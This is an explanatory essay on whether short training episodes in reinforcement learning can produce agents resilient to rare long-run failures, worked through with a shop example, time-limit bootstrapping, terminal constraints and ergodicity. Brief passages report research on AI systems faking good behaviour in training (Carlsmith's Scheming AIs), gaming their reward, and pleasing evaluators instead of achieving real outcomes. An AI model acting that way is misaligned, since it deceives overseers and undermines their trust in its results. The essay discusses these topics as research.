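# Short-horizon training and resilience to rare long-run failures

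## The question, its terms and where it came from

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts and receives a score, and the training procedure adjusts the program to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of this training consists of short attempts, so a program that will later manage a warehouse or a company's accounts for months may have practised only on tasks that lasted minutes or hours. Over months, a supplier may go bankrupt or a server may fail, but such events almost never happen in any given hour. The question is whether training on short tasks can still produce a program whose plans survive these events, and whether a very large amount of short training would make up for their rarity.

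### Agents, episodes and rewards

Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the basic set-up as a loop. An agent observes its environment and chooses an action, and the environment responds with a new observation. A number called the reward scores each step. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it knows into an action. If a software agent runs a small online shop, for example, the environment is the shop with its customers and suppliers, the actions are orders, prices and replies to complaints, and the reward is profit.

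Training changes the policy to raise the expected sum of rewards, which is the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis on agents that can cope with unfamiliar settings, gives the same objective for standard reinforcement learning. A policy that usually does very well can have a high average even if it occasionally fails disastrously.

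An episode is one training attempt at a task, from its start until it ends and is scored. Murphy separates episodic tasks, which end when the environment reaches a terminal state that yields no further reward, from continual tasks, which can go on forever and usually aim to maximise the average reward per step. If the number of steps is fixed in advance, the task is a finite-horizon problem. When an episode ends, the trainer starts another from a fresh initial state, and the agent typically resets its memory too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a further class, tasks that never end but in which later rewards count for less. If the shop's agent practises on single days and then trades indefinitely, it trains on one class of problem and works on another.

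The weighting of later rewards is called discounting. The return from a given moment is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ, the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. In Murphy's example γ is 0.99, and a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and for 0.84 after 17. At γ = 0 the agent is interested only in the immediate reward. The sum also stops when the episode does: Murphy's definition sets the return to zero from the final step onwards. Many training methods learn an estimate of the return still to come from each state, known as a value function.

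### How language models become agents

Many current agents are language models. Their developers first pre-train them on a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one), then train them with reinforcement learning. *AgentRL* (2025) summarises how this second stage developed. Developers began with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model, trained on people's judgements, supplies the reward. They went on to verifiable rewards, which are used where an automatic check can determine whether an answer is right. Multi-turn training extends this to tasks in which the model acts many times within one attempt, running a command or a search, reading the result, and acting again.

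*TRACE* (2026) explains that the reward in such training usually arrives only after the whole attempt is complete, for instance from a check on the final answer. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, compares the scores of several attempts at the same task. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists delayed rewards among the reasons researchers had studied multi-turn training so little.

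An attempt can also end because it reaches a set limit. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), the models answer questions using a search tool, and an attempt stops when the model gives its answer, signals the end of its text, or runs out of turns or tokens. The developers of a language-model agent therefore choose the maximum length of an episode.

### Four lengths that share the name "horizon"

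Writers on this subject use "horizon" for at least four different quantities, and arguments about long tasks go wrong when the meaning changes partway through.

Episode length is how long one training attempt lasts, in steps or in time. For the shop agent it is one day. Deployment length is how long the agent runs in use after training.

The discount factor also sets a length, the number of steps beyond which rewards hardly count. Murphy notes that if γ = 1 − 1/T, the agent in effect expects to live for about T steps. With steps of a tenth of a second, a γ of 0.95 corresponds to two seconds. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (2021) uses the same formula for what it calls the "effective horizon", and describes an agent that lengthens this horizon as data come in. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has a stricter version, which *AIXIjs* (2017) adopts. It counts the steps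 needed to cover all but a small share ε of the total discount weight. For ordinary discounting this is log ε / log γ, rounded up. The two versions can differ a good deal. At γ = 0.99 the simple formula gives 100 steps, but 37% of the weight lies beyond them, and covering 95% of it takes 299 steps.

Setting the discount factor γ very close to 1 does not lengthen an episode. If the trainer stops every attempt at closing time, nothing that happens overnight counts toward the score unless the training method adds an estimate of it.

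Effective horizon length is the amount of experience it takes, on average, to tell whether a small change to a model made it better or worse. Despite the similar name, it measures something different from the discount-based term. It comes from a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra forecast the computing needed to train a transformative AI system. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (2023) describes the need for training data as proportional to effective horizon length, which reflects the sparsity and noise of rewards as well as the length of the task. In the shop, where each episode lasts one day, a few days of trading may show whether a new way of answering complaints works. A backup of the order records makes no difference to takings on almost every day, so it takes a great many days to tell whether the backup is worth its price.

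Time horizon measures what finished systems can do. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. It does not measure how long a model can work alone, and models usually finish the tasks much faster than people do. The estimates have wide error bars. For Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, METR gives about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. A 50% threshold is also too coarse to measure resilience to rare failures, because an event that ruins one attempt in a thousand would hardly change the figure, whether or not the model had any defence against it.

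### Resilient plans

A resilient plan is one that still succeeds after disturbances its maker did not foresee. Spare capacity, such as cash in the bank, can make a plan resilient, and so can hedging, such as a second supplier. Detecting problems early and having a practised way to recover also help.

A plan can do well on average without being resilient to rare failures. Suppose a shop earns 105 a month if it buys everything from the cheapest supplier, and 100 if it splits its orders between two. Once in five years, the cheapest supplier stops delivering for a month. The shop earns nothing that month if it relies on that supplier alone, and 50 if it uses both. Over sixty months, the single-supplier plan earns 59 × 105 = 6,195 and the split plan earns 59 × 100 + 50 = 5,950, so the fragile plan has the better average.

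That sum assumes that the shop can survive an empty month. If the stoppage leaves it unable to pay its rent, it closes and loses all later income too. An average over the shop's whole life would include that loss, unlike an average over separate months, and could well favour two suppliers. The difference between resilient plans and plans that are merely good on average therefore depends partly on how long a period the average covers.

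The rest of the difference remains however carefully the average is calculated, because any average covers only the disturbances that a person or a set of training data included in it. Resilience as defined above also concerns disturbances that were not included.

### Where the question came from

The question in this form goes back to a 2022 discussion on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI. The post that started it, *The Scale Problem in AI*, is mainly about prediction. It considers an agent whose planner can query a world model, a learned predictor of what the environment will do next. Developers usually record episodes of some fixed length L and adjust the model until it predicts them well. The post argues that the model will then have trouble with anything that takes much longer than L. If L is fifteen seconds, the model may learn how objects bump into each other, but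 it will probably not learn how people organise in long-term politics.

The post allows for exceptions. A model of short events may extrapolate to a long train journey, because the journey consists of many short events of a familiar kind. Extrapolation is also plausible where the whole state of the environment is visible, although a footnote adds that some effects are negligible over a span of L but important over much longer ones.

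One commenter objected that performance need not decline as tasks get longer, because an agent with more time can use it to recover from errors, guess and check, or pay others to do the work. Another commenter turned from prediction to planning, using a "CEO-bot" as the example. They argued that a long-term planner is more likely to meet tail risks (rare events that do great harm), and bigger ones, because there is more time for them to occur. Their examples were recessions, market shifts, and subordinate bots that pursue the wrong measure for a while before anyone notices. Success then depends on plans that can withstand larger and larger "unknown unknowns", dangers the planner hasn't even thought of. The commenter granted that short tasks also require some of this resilience. But short episodes so rarely fail for lack of it that agents trained only on them might have to be "trained extremely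 hard" before they could generalise. The commenter did not estimate how hard.

The objector was unconvinced, arguing that tail risks by definition probably will not happen, that people are supposedly bad at handling them too, and that an agent can deal with most of them at once by becoming very rich very quickly. The objector added that an AI can read about past crashes in its training text. The other commenter agreed that people handle tail risks badly, but narrowed the worry to how well reinforcement learning would generalise across task lengths in the near term. The commenter said an agent that could turn written history into probabilities would largely have overcome that problem.

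In the same reply the commenter redefined "tail risk" as an event with "too low a frequency in the training distribution" for the agent to be well calibrated. An agent is well calibrated if events it gives a one-in-a-thousand chance happen about one time in a thousand. Under this definition, rarity depends on how often an event appears in the agent's training, not on how often it happens in the world. A banking crisis may be a tail risk for an agent trained on last year's trading days but not for one trained on two centuries of them.

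It also differs from another natural definition, in which a rare failure is a damaging event that most training episodes do not contain. An event that occurs in only one of every 1,000 episodes can still occur often enough, over a long course of training, for an agent to learn its frequency. Much of the disagreement about "trained extremely hard" comes from the difference between these two definitions.

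Others in the thread connected the post with Cotra's report, and one summed up the report's concern as "how long are training episodes". That is close, but it conflates episode length with effective horizon length. Long episodes tend to slow learning, but sparse or noisy rewards can slow it just as much even when every episode is short, and rare failures make rewards sparse.

### The argument and its premises

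The comment on the CEO-bot is only a paragraph long and leaves most of its reasoning implicit. Written out, the argument needs three premises:

- A long deployment meets more rare failures than a short one (the deployment premise).
- A short episode seldom contains a rare failure (the episode premise).
- An agent learns only what its training rewards (the reward premise).

If all of them hold, short training teaches resilience slowly, and where "seldom" amounts to "never" it does not teach it at all.

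The deployment premise follows almost from arithmetic for any danger that does not fade with time, but it does not quite show that long deployments are harder to survive. If the objector is right that time is a resource, an agent in a long deployment meets more trouble but also has more opportunity to recover, though that opportunity helps little when a single failure ends the business immediately.

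The reward premise is more doubtful, because of the word "only". Training may reward one thing and also teach something more general. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) give evidence of this in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*. They tested a small language model before and after multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which each attempt had a limited number of turns and was scored at the end. They put both versions in the same situations and rated the next action of each. Training did not improve these individual actions. The trained version chose better in only 42.8% of situations on FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing ice without falling into a hole, and in 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, a programming benchmark.

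The researchers then inserted a wrong action just before the situation they were testing. After this error, the trained version chose better than the untrained one in 65.7% of cases on FrozenLake and 67.3% on DeepCoder-MT. When both versions continued from there, the trained one completed the FrozenLake task 51.3% of the time and the untrained one 38.6%. On DeepCoder-MT, the trained version succeeded 38.5% of the time and the untrained one 22.9%. Training on short attempts with a single score at the end had taught the model to recover from mistakes, although no part of the reward was specifically for recovery.

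The experiment shows that capped episodes can produce a general habit of repair, but not whether that habit extends to problems the agent has never met. Calling this resilience to rare failures would overstate the result, because the inserted errors were single wrong moves, which were not ruinous and which an agent in training often makes by itself. Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained model's overall advantage shrank, and on some tasks reversed, when they allowed fewer turns. That fits the objector's remark about time, since repairs use up turns.

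### A shop with one hazard

To put numbers on the episode premise, suppose the shop agent earns 1 unit a day. It trains on one-day episodes and then runs the shop for 365 days. Each day, the server has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing and destroying the only copy of the order and customer records, which would end the business for good. A nightly backup prevents this and costs 0.01 units a day, or 3.65 units over the year.

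The server almost certainly survives any one episode. The chance that it survives every day of a year-long deployment is 0.999³⁶⁵, or about 0.69, so a shop without backups has roughly a 31% chance of ruin within the year. Over two years the chance of ruin rises to 52%, so the objector's point that a tail risk probably will not happen holds for a day or a year, but not for two years. Real businesses also face more than one hazard. With ten independent hazards of this size, the chance of avoiding all of them for a year is below 3%.

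The example is deliberately easy. It has one danger, which occurs at a constant rate, and making a backup protects against it completely with little effort. An agent that learned to make the backup would have learned one precaution, which is much less than learning to make resilient plans.

### Four kinds of rare failure

The server failure is a random shock, a rare failure with a roughly constant hazard rate. The hazard rate is the chance of failure per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. When this rate is constant, a failure is as likely on the first day as on the three-hundredth, if the server has lasted that long, so it can happen in any episode, however short.

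For learning, the quantity that matters is exposure, the number of times that a given kind of failure occurs in all of training. The expected exposure to a random shock is

exposure = number of episodes × episode length × hazard rate

and it makes no difference how a trainer divides the total time into episodes. A million one-day episodes add up to 1,000,000 / 365, or about 2,740 years. They contain about 1,000 server failures, give or take thirty or so. So would 2,740 unbroken years of trading, if the shop could reopen on the morning after each ruin. The episode premise is therefore true of each episode and misleading about training as a whole. A statistician with 1,000 recorded failures could estimate the hazard rate to within about 3%, and by the commenter's definition the server failure need not be a tail risk for this agent at all. Whether the agent's policy would draw the same lesson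 from the same 1,000 failures depends on what they cost it in reward.

An accumulated failure needs a build-up longer than one episode. Suppose the agent orders slightly more stock each day than it sells. The surplus ties up a little cash each day, nobody notices, and after 200 days the shop has no money left to pay its suppliers. The hazard rate is zero for more than six months and then jumps almost to certainty. If each training episode lasts one day and starts with a healthy shop, a million episodes cover about 2,740 years of trading without a single failure of this kind, because every new episode restores the cash. The episode premise therefore holds in its most extreme form for accumulated failures, and more training of the same kind does not help.

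But it holds only as long as every episode starts from a healthy shop. The trainer chooses the initial states and could choose shops that are already in trouble. If episodes began with equal probability at each of the 200 stages of the build-up, one in 200 would begin on the last day, and a million episodes would contain 5,000 failures, five times as many as the server produces. Such starting points are difficult to obtain, because somebody has to know about the build-up beforehand or have records of long runs to take them from. Even then, an agent that starts on the last day sees the collapse when it is too late to order less, so it still has to learn to order less on the earlier days, when the surplus arose.

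In a delayed failure, the cause occurs within an episode and the harm comes after it ends. For example, an agent sells a batch of cheap phone chargers on Monday, and the refunds and complaints come in three weeks later. This case depends mainly on the reward premise rather than the episode premise, since the cause may be present in training every day. If an agent learns what training rewards, and training counts Monday's sales without the refunds, the agent learns to sell bad chargers. The original argument was that resilience comes slowly or not at all, which understates the problem here, because more training makes the agent worse. However, the trainer could fix this without lengthening the task, by waiting three weeks before calculating the score.

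Changed conditions are a lasting shift in the environment that the training data never contained. A new customs law, for example, may end the cheap imports on which the shop depends. Exposure is zero, as it is for accumulated failures, but here there are no records from which to take better starting points, and a later score would not help either. The deployment premise also becomes vaguer, because a shift without precedent has no known hazard rate, although it surely becomes more likely over a longer period. This case mainly challenges the word "only" in the reward premise. If agents learn nothing beyond what training rewards, no amount of training before the new law, short or long, prepares them for it. An agent that does cope must be drawing on something more general, perhaps a habit of keeping cash in reserve, the kind of repair that Zhu and colleagues observed, or something it has read.

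The commenter who raised the CEO-bot had this sort of case in mind when the discussion turned to learning from history. They observed that generals study everything that came before them and still get it wrong in new ways every time.

Whether an event is a change of conditions or a random shock depends on the training data as much as on the event. A recession is a change of conditions for an agent trained on data from ten calm years. If the data instead cover a hundred and fifty years and include many recessions, the agent can treat the next one as a shock with a known rate, provided that it resembles the earlier ones.

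## What a short episode leaves out of the reward

The shop agent can see enough server failures in training to know their odds exactly and still learn to run the shop without backups. A server failure costs the business everything it would have earned afterwards, but when an episode ends at closing time, the reward includes only that day's takings, and a backup is not worth its price over a single day. More training on these episodes therefore brings the agent closer to the wrong policy.

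### One day against a year

Suppose a server failure wipes out the earnings from that day and every later day. An agent that skips the backup earns 1 unit with probability 0.999 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 0.999. An agent that makes the backup gives up 0.01 units and earns 0.99 for certain. Skipping earns 0.009 units more on average, so an agent trained on one-day episodes learns to skip the backup.

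Over a year, the agent without backups earns its unit on a given day only if the server has survived every day so far. Its expected income is

0.999 + 0.999² + 0.999³ + … + 0.999³⁶⁵ ≈ 306

while the agent with backups earns 365 × 0.99, or about 361. The policy that wins on every single day loses about 15% of the year's income. The order changes early, too. Over any period of 20 days or more, always making the backup earns more than never making it.

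Let V be the income the agent can still expect after today if the shop survives. Skipping the backup is worth 0.999 × (1 + V) and making it is worth 0.99 + V, so making the backup is better whenever V is more than 9. A one-day episode in effect sets V to zero. The trainer needs only a rough estimate of V to correct this, because the true figure is about 360 at the start of the year and any value above 9 leads to the right choice.

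Longer episodes help, but the problem remains near the end of each one. An agent trained on year-long episodes would make backups until ten days before the end of December and then stop, because by then V has fallen below 9. Stopping makes sense only if the shop really closes at New Year. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes similar behavior in a simulated one-legged robot that had 300 steps to travel as far as possible. When its input included the time remaining, the robot learned to hop efficiently and then throw itself forward just before the limit, when the resulting fall could no longer reduce its reward.

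A trainer might hope to avoid all this by not resetting the shop between episodes, so that a failure on Monday leaves nothing to sell on Tuesday. Whether that works depends on the training method. Joe Carlsmith discusses this in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training. He defines the "incentivized episode" as the span of time over which training directly penalises a model for ignoring consequences, and warns that it may differ from what the trainer calls an episode.

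Krueger and colleagues (2020) ran experiments in which an agent could each day either take 1 unit of reward or give 10 units to the next day's agent. Simple policy-gradient methods, which make actions more likely if they scored well within the episode, learned to take the 1 unit. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of what each action is worth, learned under some settings to give the 10 units away almost 90% of the time. So an agent trained in an environment where damage lasts won't necessarily learn to prevent it. To ensure that it does, the trainer has to count losses that come after an episode in that episode's reward.

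### Treating the time limit as a cut-off

A time limit can mark the end of a task or just the point at which the trainer stops an episode. Pardo and colleagues argue that training should handle the two cases differently. If the task ends at the limit, the agent should know how much time remains, and a last reckless jump is correct. If the task would have continued, the limit only helps the trainer show the agent many different situations, and the score should include an estimate of the reward that would have followed.

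The estimate comes from the value function. After each step, the training method moves its estimate for the current state towards a target:

- target = r, if the environment itself ended the episode
- target = r + γ × v(s′), in every other case, including a time limit

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor and v(s′) is the current estimate of the return from s′. Using this estimate to improve another is called bootstrapping. Pardo and colleagues say a common mistake is to leave out the second term, γv(s′), when an episode reaches its time limit, as if no more reward could follow.

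In the shop, a dead server really ends the business, so no future value is added. A day that closes normally earns its takings plus the discounted value of the shop the next morning. If the estimate of that value starts at zero, it rises to about 1 after the first round of updates and about 2 after the second. Once it passes about 9, the agent starts making backups, although no episode has lasted longer than a day. At γ = 0.99, the estimate settles at 99 units. At γ = 0.9, which corresponds to looking about ten days ahead, the discounted future is worth only 8.9 units, and the agent keeps skipping backups even though the trainer has handled the time limit correctly.

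The method worked well in Pardo and colleagues' tests. Their one-legged robot trained on 200-step episodes and then hopped for at least a million steps, or two hours. In a comparison using 300-step episodes, agents that treated the time limit as a true ending did significantly worse. Another task was to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough to reach one target. When given 1,000 steps, the agent with bootstrapping reached far more targets than the standard agent. These are small simulated tasks, but they show that skills learned in short episodes can last through much longer runs.

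They also involve frequent failures. A hopping robot falls constantly while it is learning, which gives the value function plenty of data on which positions lead to a fall. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that bootstrapping needs reliable predictions, and that short episodes from a fixed starting point may never reach much of what the agent needs to learn about. They recommend varying the starting states.

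That advice matters for failures that build up gradually, such as the shop's growing surplus of stock, which uses up the cash after 200 days. If every episode starts with a healthy shop, the value function is never trained on a shop with 150 days of surplus, so it extrapolates from healthy ones. Bootstrapping then adds an estimate to the score that doesn't reflect the coming loss. If episodes start at all 200 stages of the build-up, the estimate for the last stage falls first. Episodes that start one day earlier end in that last stage, so their estimate falls next, and the drop spreads back one day at a time until the agent has a reason to order less at the beginning. Discounting weakens this effect, so at γ = 0.99 a loss 200 days ahead counts for about 13% of its size.

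The value function can account for a delayed failure, such as refunds for bad chargers sold on Monday, only if two requirements are met. The agent's information at closing time must show that the chargers were bad, and some other episodes must have started in a shop where the refunds were about to arrive. No such episodes are available for failures caused by changed conditions.

Bootstrapping also requires a value function, which GRPO and some other methods for training language models don't use. A trainer who uses such a method and cuts attempts short has to estimate future reward some other way.

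### Ending every plan in a safe place

Chemical plant engineers have long used planners that look only a short way ahead. In model predictive control, a computer uses a model of the plant to find the best sequence of N actions, carries out the first one, measures the result and plans again. The plant may run for years on plans that each cover a few minutes. In *Nominal Model Predictive Control*, Grüne (2013) gives conditions under which this method is safe indefinitely, and says a 2000 survey by Mayne, Rawlings and colleagues was probably the first to treat them systematically.

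One condition is that every plan must end inside a set of states chosen by the engineer, called the terminal set. From any state in this set, there must be an action that keeps the plant in the set. Suppose today's plan reaches the terminal set after N steps. Tomorrow the planner can keep the remaining N − 1 steps and add one action that stays in the set, which gives it another valid N-step plan. The same holds on every later day, so the planner never gets stuck and the plant always satisfies its constraints, even though no plan covers more than N steps.

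The other condition puts a price on the final state. The engineer adds a terminal cost F, and inside the terminal set there must always be a suitable action for which

F(next state) − F(current state) ≤ −(cost of the step)

Each such step lowers the terminal cost F by at least the cost of the step. F is then at least as large as the total future cost of continuing from that state, so a planner cannot make a plan's cost look lower by deferring costs until after the plan ends. If the cost of a step also grows with the distance from a desired operating point, the plant settles at that point.

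A shop planner that looks one day ahead could follow a rule that it must end every day with at least 20 units of cash. The rule meets the condition on terminal sets, because a shop with 20 units can order exactly what it sells and stay at that level. The planner may still order too much for a while, but it has to stop when the cash falls to 20, which prevents the collapse after 200 days. A value function would have needed data from failing shops to learn this, while a person can write the rule knowing only that a shop needs cash to pay its suppliers.

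But the guarantee depends on the model. Grüne assumes that any mismatch between the model and the real plant is small enough to neglect, and refers to other methods for cases where it isn't. If the shop's model contains no server failures, a shop without backups can stay in the terminal set forever, and the proof that the planner is safe still holds. Grüne also notes that sets of states in which a system can always remain are generally very difficult to construct, and a business can fail in many more ways than a tank of chemicals can.

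A planner can do without terminal sets and costs by looking further ahead. Grüne shows that some finite N is enough if the total cost from any state stays within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible cost of the next step. This approach is poorly suited to rare failures because a day's surplus stock costs almost nothing compared with the collapse it eventually helps to cause. The larger that ratio, the further ahead the planner has to look.

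### Scoring a day by its prospects

A trainer can also keep the episode short and have someone judge its likely later effects. Carlsmith considers an AI meant to maximise a company's profit over a year. Training it on many year-long attempts would take too long, so the trainer might reward short-term behaviour that seems likely to lead to profit later. *MONA* (2025), short for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval", defines such a reward as the immediate reward plus an approval term, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action has improved future prospects. Training optimises only for this sum, so the agent gains nothing from schemes with later benefits unless the overseer can see their point. This is meant to prevent agents from learning long, obscure strategies for gaming their reward, but the approval term could also make an agent guard against failures after the episode.

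In the shop example, approval of the backup has to exceed 0.009 units. An overseer who knows the true hazard rate and expects the shop to trade for a year would give it about 0.001 × 360, or 0.36. The overseer could underestimate the hazard rate by a factor of nearly 40 and still teach the right policy, because even someone who believed that servers fail once in 40,000 days, about 110 years, would give almost exactly the 0.009 needed. But an overseer who had never thought of server failures would give nothing, and the agent would skip its backups. Relying on an overseer's judgment of future prospects can therefore work despite a large error in the odds of a known danger, but it gives no protection against a danger the overseer has overlooked.

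A judge has an advantage over a value function because the judge can use knowledge from outside the agent's training. People have seen servers fail in other shops and know what customers do with bad chargers, so they can give Monday's sale a lower score on Monday.

Carlsmith worries that the AI may learn to please the evaluator instead of producing the long-term result, and that even an honest evaluation is noisier than a reward based on what actually happened. An evaluator may see that a company is likely to be doing well in three years but miss the harm it will do to others along the way, which a reward given after three years could take into account. In a footnote, he considers a perfect predictor, whose scores would train the model exactly as the real outcomes would. Actual evaluators predict worst where they have the least experience, which includes rare failures. Carlsmith also worries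 that rewarding long-term thinking on such imprecise evidence could give an AI long-term goals that nobody intended.

### Losses that compound

Bootstrapping, terminal costs and judgements of future prospects all make the score reflect more of the future. But an agent that takes the whole future into account can still choose a strategy that leads to ruin if it maximises average wealth when gains and losses compound.

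*The Ergodicity Problem in Economics* (Peters, 2019) illustrates this with a coin toss. Heads adds 50% to a player's wealth and tails takes away 40%. The average gain is 5% a round, so someone who maximises average wealth will stake everything every time. But one head and one tail multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so a player with ordinary luck loses about 5% a round. After 100 rounds, players who started with 100 units have about 13,000 on average, while the median player has about half a unit. A tiny number of very lucky players account for the difference. Processes like this are non-ergodic, meaning that the average over many parallel runs differs from the average along one long run.

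In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) tested whether ordinary training produces a policy that does well on average but loses nearly everything in a typical run. Their agent chose what share of its wealth to stake, and learned with PPO, a standard algorithm, over 100,000 episodes. In 100 runs of 1,000 rounds each, starting from 100 units, the trained policy ended with a median of 0.00025 units. Across a million runs the mean was about 48,000 units, so the training had roughly achieved its objective of maximizing the average result.

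The researchers then changed the reward from the gain in wealth to the gain in the logarithm of wealth. A fall from 100 to 50 now lowers the reward by as much as a rise from 100 to 200 raises it. The best stake under this reward is 25%, which makes typical wealth grow by about 0.6% a round. The trained agents finished with a median of 5,645 units. The logarithm suits this game because each round multiplies wealth. For games with unknown rules, the researchers estimated a suitable transformation from past returns. In the coin toss, the estimated transformation gave a median of about 17,500 units.

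They also tested a learned transformation on two standard control tasks. In one, an agent practised balancing a pole on a cart for 100 steps, then was tested for 200 steps with a pole twice as long, and the transformation helped slightly. In the other, a simulated arm had to reach a point after one of its segments was made 50% longer, and only the agent trained with the transformation could do it. These results come from five runs of each method and are weak evidence about larger problems. A later review, *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026), describes this remedy and two others, and notes that all three have so far worked only in relatively simple environments.

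Another method lets the agent face the same bet many times within a single episode. It works partly because enormous winning streaks become so rare in long episodes that training hardly ever includes one, so the agent learns from typical results. But if the rare event is a disaster rather than a windfall, leaving it out of training hides the danger from the agent.

The review's opening example is more like the shop than the coin toss is. A delivery robot can take a short route worth 90 points a trip, with a 1% chance each time of being destroyed for good, or a safe route worth 80. Over a single trip, the risky route has the better average, at about 89 points. Baumann and colleagues rightly treat this as another case of non-ergodic rewards, but an ordinary average of the total reward favours the safe route if it covers 23 or more trips. In the coin toss, by contrast, staking everything has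 the highest average however long the game lasts.

Economists' older answer to the coin toss is expected-utility theory, in which people maximise the average usefulness, or utility, of their wealth instead of the average amount. Peters agrees that a person whose utility is the logarithm of wealth, as Daniel Bernoulli suggested in 1738, would refuse to play. But he argues that the growth of wealth over time explains the refusal better than the theory's appeal to psychology, and that the theory tacitly assumes ergodicity. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists’ views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility assumes nothing about processes over time and applies equally well to a single choice. Toda (2023), in *‘Ergodicity Economics’ is Pseudoscience*, finds that, in a standard investment problem, maximising growth gives the same portfolio as expected utility only if utility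 is logarithmic. Investors more cautious than that should hold less of the risky asset. He also objects that Peters's approach makes very few testable predictions.

Someone training an agent can use the logarithm without deciding which camp is right, because both score a curved function of wealth and so would turn down the all-or-nothing stake. The logarithm works even in very short episodes. Logarithmic gains from separate rounds add up, so the stake that is best for one round of the coin toss is also best for a thousand. The agent therefore needs no estimate of the future, though it still needs to have seen the losses.

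The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so an agent scored on the logarithm of its account balance would give up almost any income to avoid the slightest chance of emptying the account. Trainers can instead use a function that falls less steeply near zero, or an objective that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes.

Doctor and colleagues show how far the growth rate can mislead over a short period. A person with $10,000 plays three rounds of one of two processes. The first divides wealth by 1,000 each round, leaving a thousandth of a cent. The second multiplies wealth by ten with probability 0.9999 and otherwise reduces it to practically nothing, so the person has a better than 99.9% chance of ending with $10 million. Yet the first process has the higher average growth rate, because the near-total loss in the second is so extreme on a logarithmic scale. Almost anyone would choose the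 second for three rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, however, it has about a 63% chance of at least one near-total loss, so a trainer needs to know roughly how long the agent will run to choose between the two objectives.

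## How many episodes it takes to learn from a rare failure

Suppose the trainer has corrected the reward so that a server failure costs the shop agent everything the business would have earned afterwards. More training now moves the agent towards making backups instead of away from them. But the server rarely fails, and the agent can learn only from the failures it experiences.

### Waiting for the first failure

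Let p be the chance that a training episode contains a given failure. The chance that N episodes all escape it is (1 − p)^N. If the trainer wants a 95% chance of at least one failure, this must fall to 0.05, which gives

N = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

For the server, p is 0.001 and N is about 2,994. The first failure takes 1,000 episodes on average, but 37% of training runs of that length contain no failure. For a failure with a one-in-a-million chance per episode, N is about 3 million.

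These figures count only episodes in which the agent skips the backup, because a server failure does no harm in the others. An agent that skips the backup half the time needs twice as many episodes in total.

### Telling whether a precaution pays

Seeing one failure isn't enough to determine whether a precaution is worth taking. Let C be the loss from a failure and c the loss from taking the precaution in one episode. An agent that skips the precaution saves c in every episode but loses C in a fraction p of them, so taking the precaution gains pC − c per episode on average.

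The agent has to estimate this average from very uneven results, since almost every episode costs nothing and a few cost C. When p is small, the standard deviation of the loss is about C√p, so the average over N episodes has a standard error of C√p/√N. For the benefit to stand out from chance, it should be at least z standard errors above zero, where z is usually about 2. Solving for N gives

N ≈ z²pC² / (pC − c)²

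In the shop, a backup costs 0.01 units, and 300 units is a reasonable round figure for the loss. The backup is then worth 0.29 units a day on average, so N is 4 × 90 / 0.29², or about 4,300 episodes. Cotra's effective horizon length measures something close to N.

If the precaution costs much less than pC, the formula simplifies to z²/p. The size of the loss drops out because a loss ten times as large makes both the precaution's benefit and the variation in results ten times as large. With a one-in-a-million failure and a cheap precaution, the agent needs about 4 million episodes, which will contain about four failures. Whether a precaution is cheap also depends on p. If such a failure costs 300 units, preventing it is worth only 0.0003 units per episode, so a backup that costs 0.01 units per episode would waste money.

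The agent needs more episodes to judge a more expensive precaution. If the shop's backup cost 0.2 units a day, the agent would need 36,000 episodes, and at 0.29 units it would need 3.6 million. A wrong choice does little harm at 0.29 units, since the backup is worth barely more than it costs.

The formula treats the average loss as if it followed a bell curve, which is a poor fit with only four failures. The error is small for a cheap precaution, because a single failure in 4,300 episodes is enough to tip the average in favour of the backup, and the chance of meeting none is about 1.4%. The formula also assumes that the precaution always works, that episodes are independent, and that the agent compares the right two options. An agent that loses its business without knowing which of its many omissions was responsible will need many more than four failures to learn.

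It also assumes that nothing else affects the score. Suppose the shop's daily takings vary with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and the agent compares days with a backup to days without one. This variation hardly matters for the server, and the agent needs about 4,400 days of each kind. But it makes a one-in-a-million failure that costs 300 units much harder to detect. The agent then needs about 93 million days of each kind instead of 4 million, even if the precaution is almost free.

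### The curse of rarity

In *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022), Henry Liu and Shuo Feng, who study self-driving cars at the University of Michigan, describe a general version of this problem. Most training methods average over a batch of data to estimate a gradient, the direction in which to adjust a neural network's parameters to improve its score. Liu and Feng suppose that only a small share ρ of the data, such as near misses and crashes, carries information about safety. The contributions of ordinary driving cancel out in the long run, but they add random variation to the estimate from any one batch.

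Liu and Feng compare the usual average with one that sets the contributions of ordinary samples to zero. Both give the right gradient on average. If ordinary and critical samples contribute terms of the same typical size, the usual average has at least 1/ρ times the variance of the other, where ρ is the fraction of samples that are critical. When one sample in a million is critical, the variance is at least a million times as large. Liu and Feng defend the assumption of equal typical size mainly for the beginning of training, when the network's parameters are still random.

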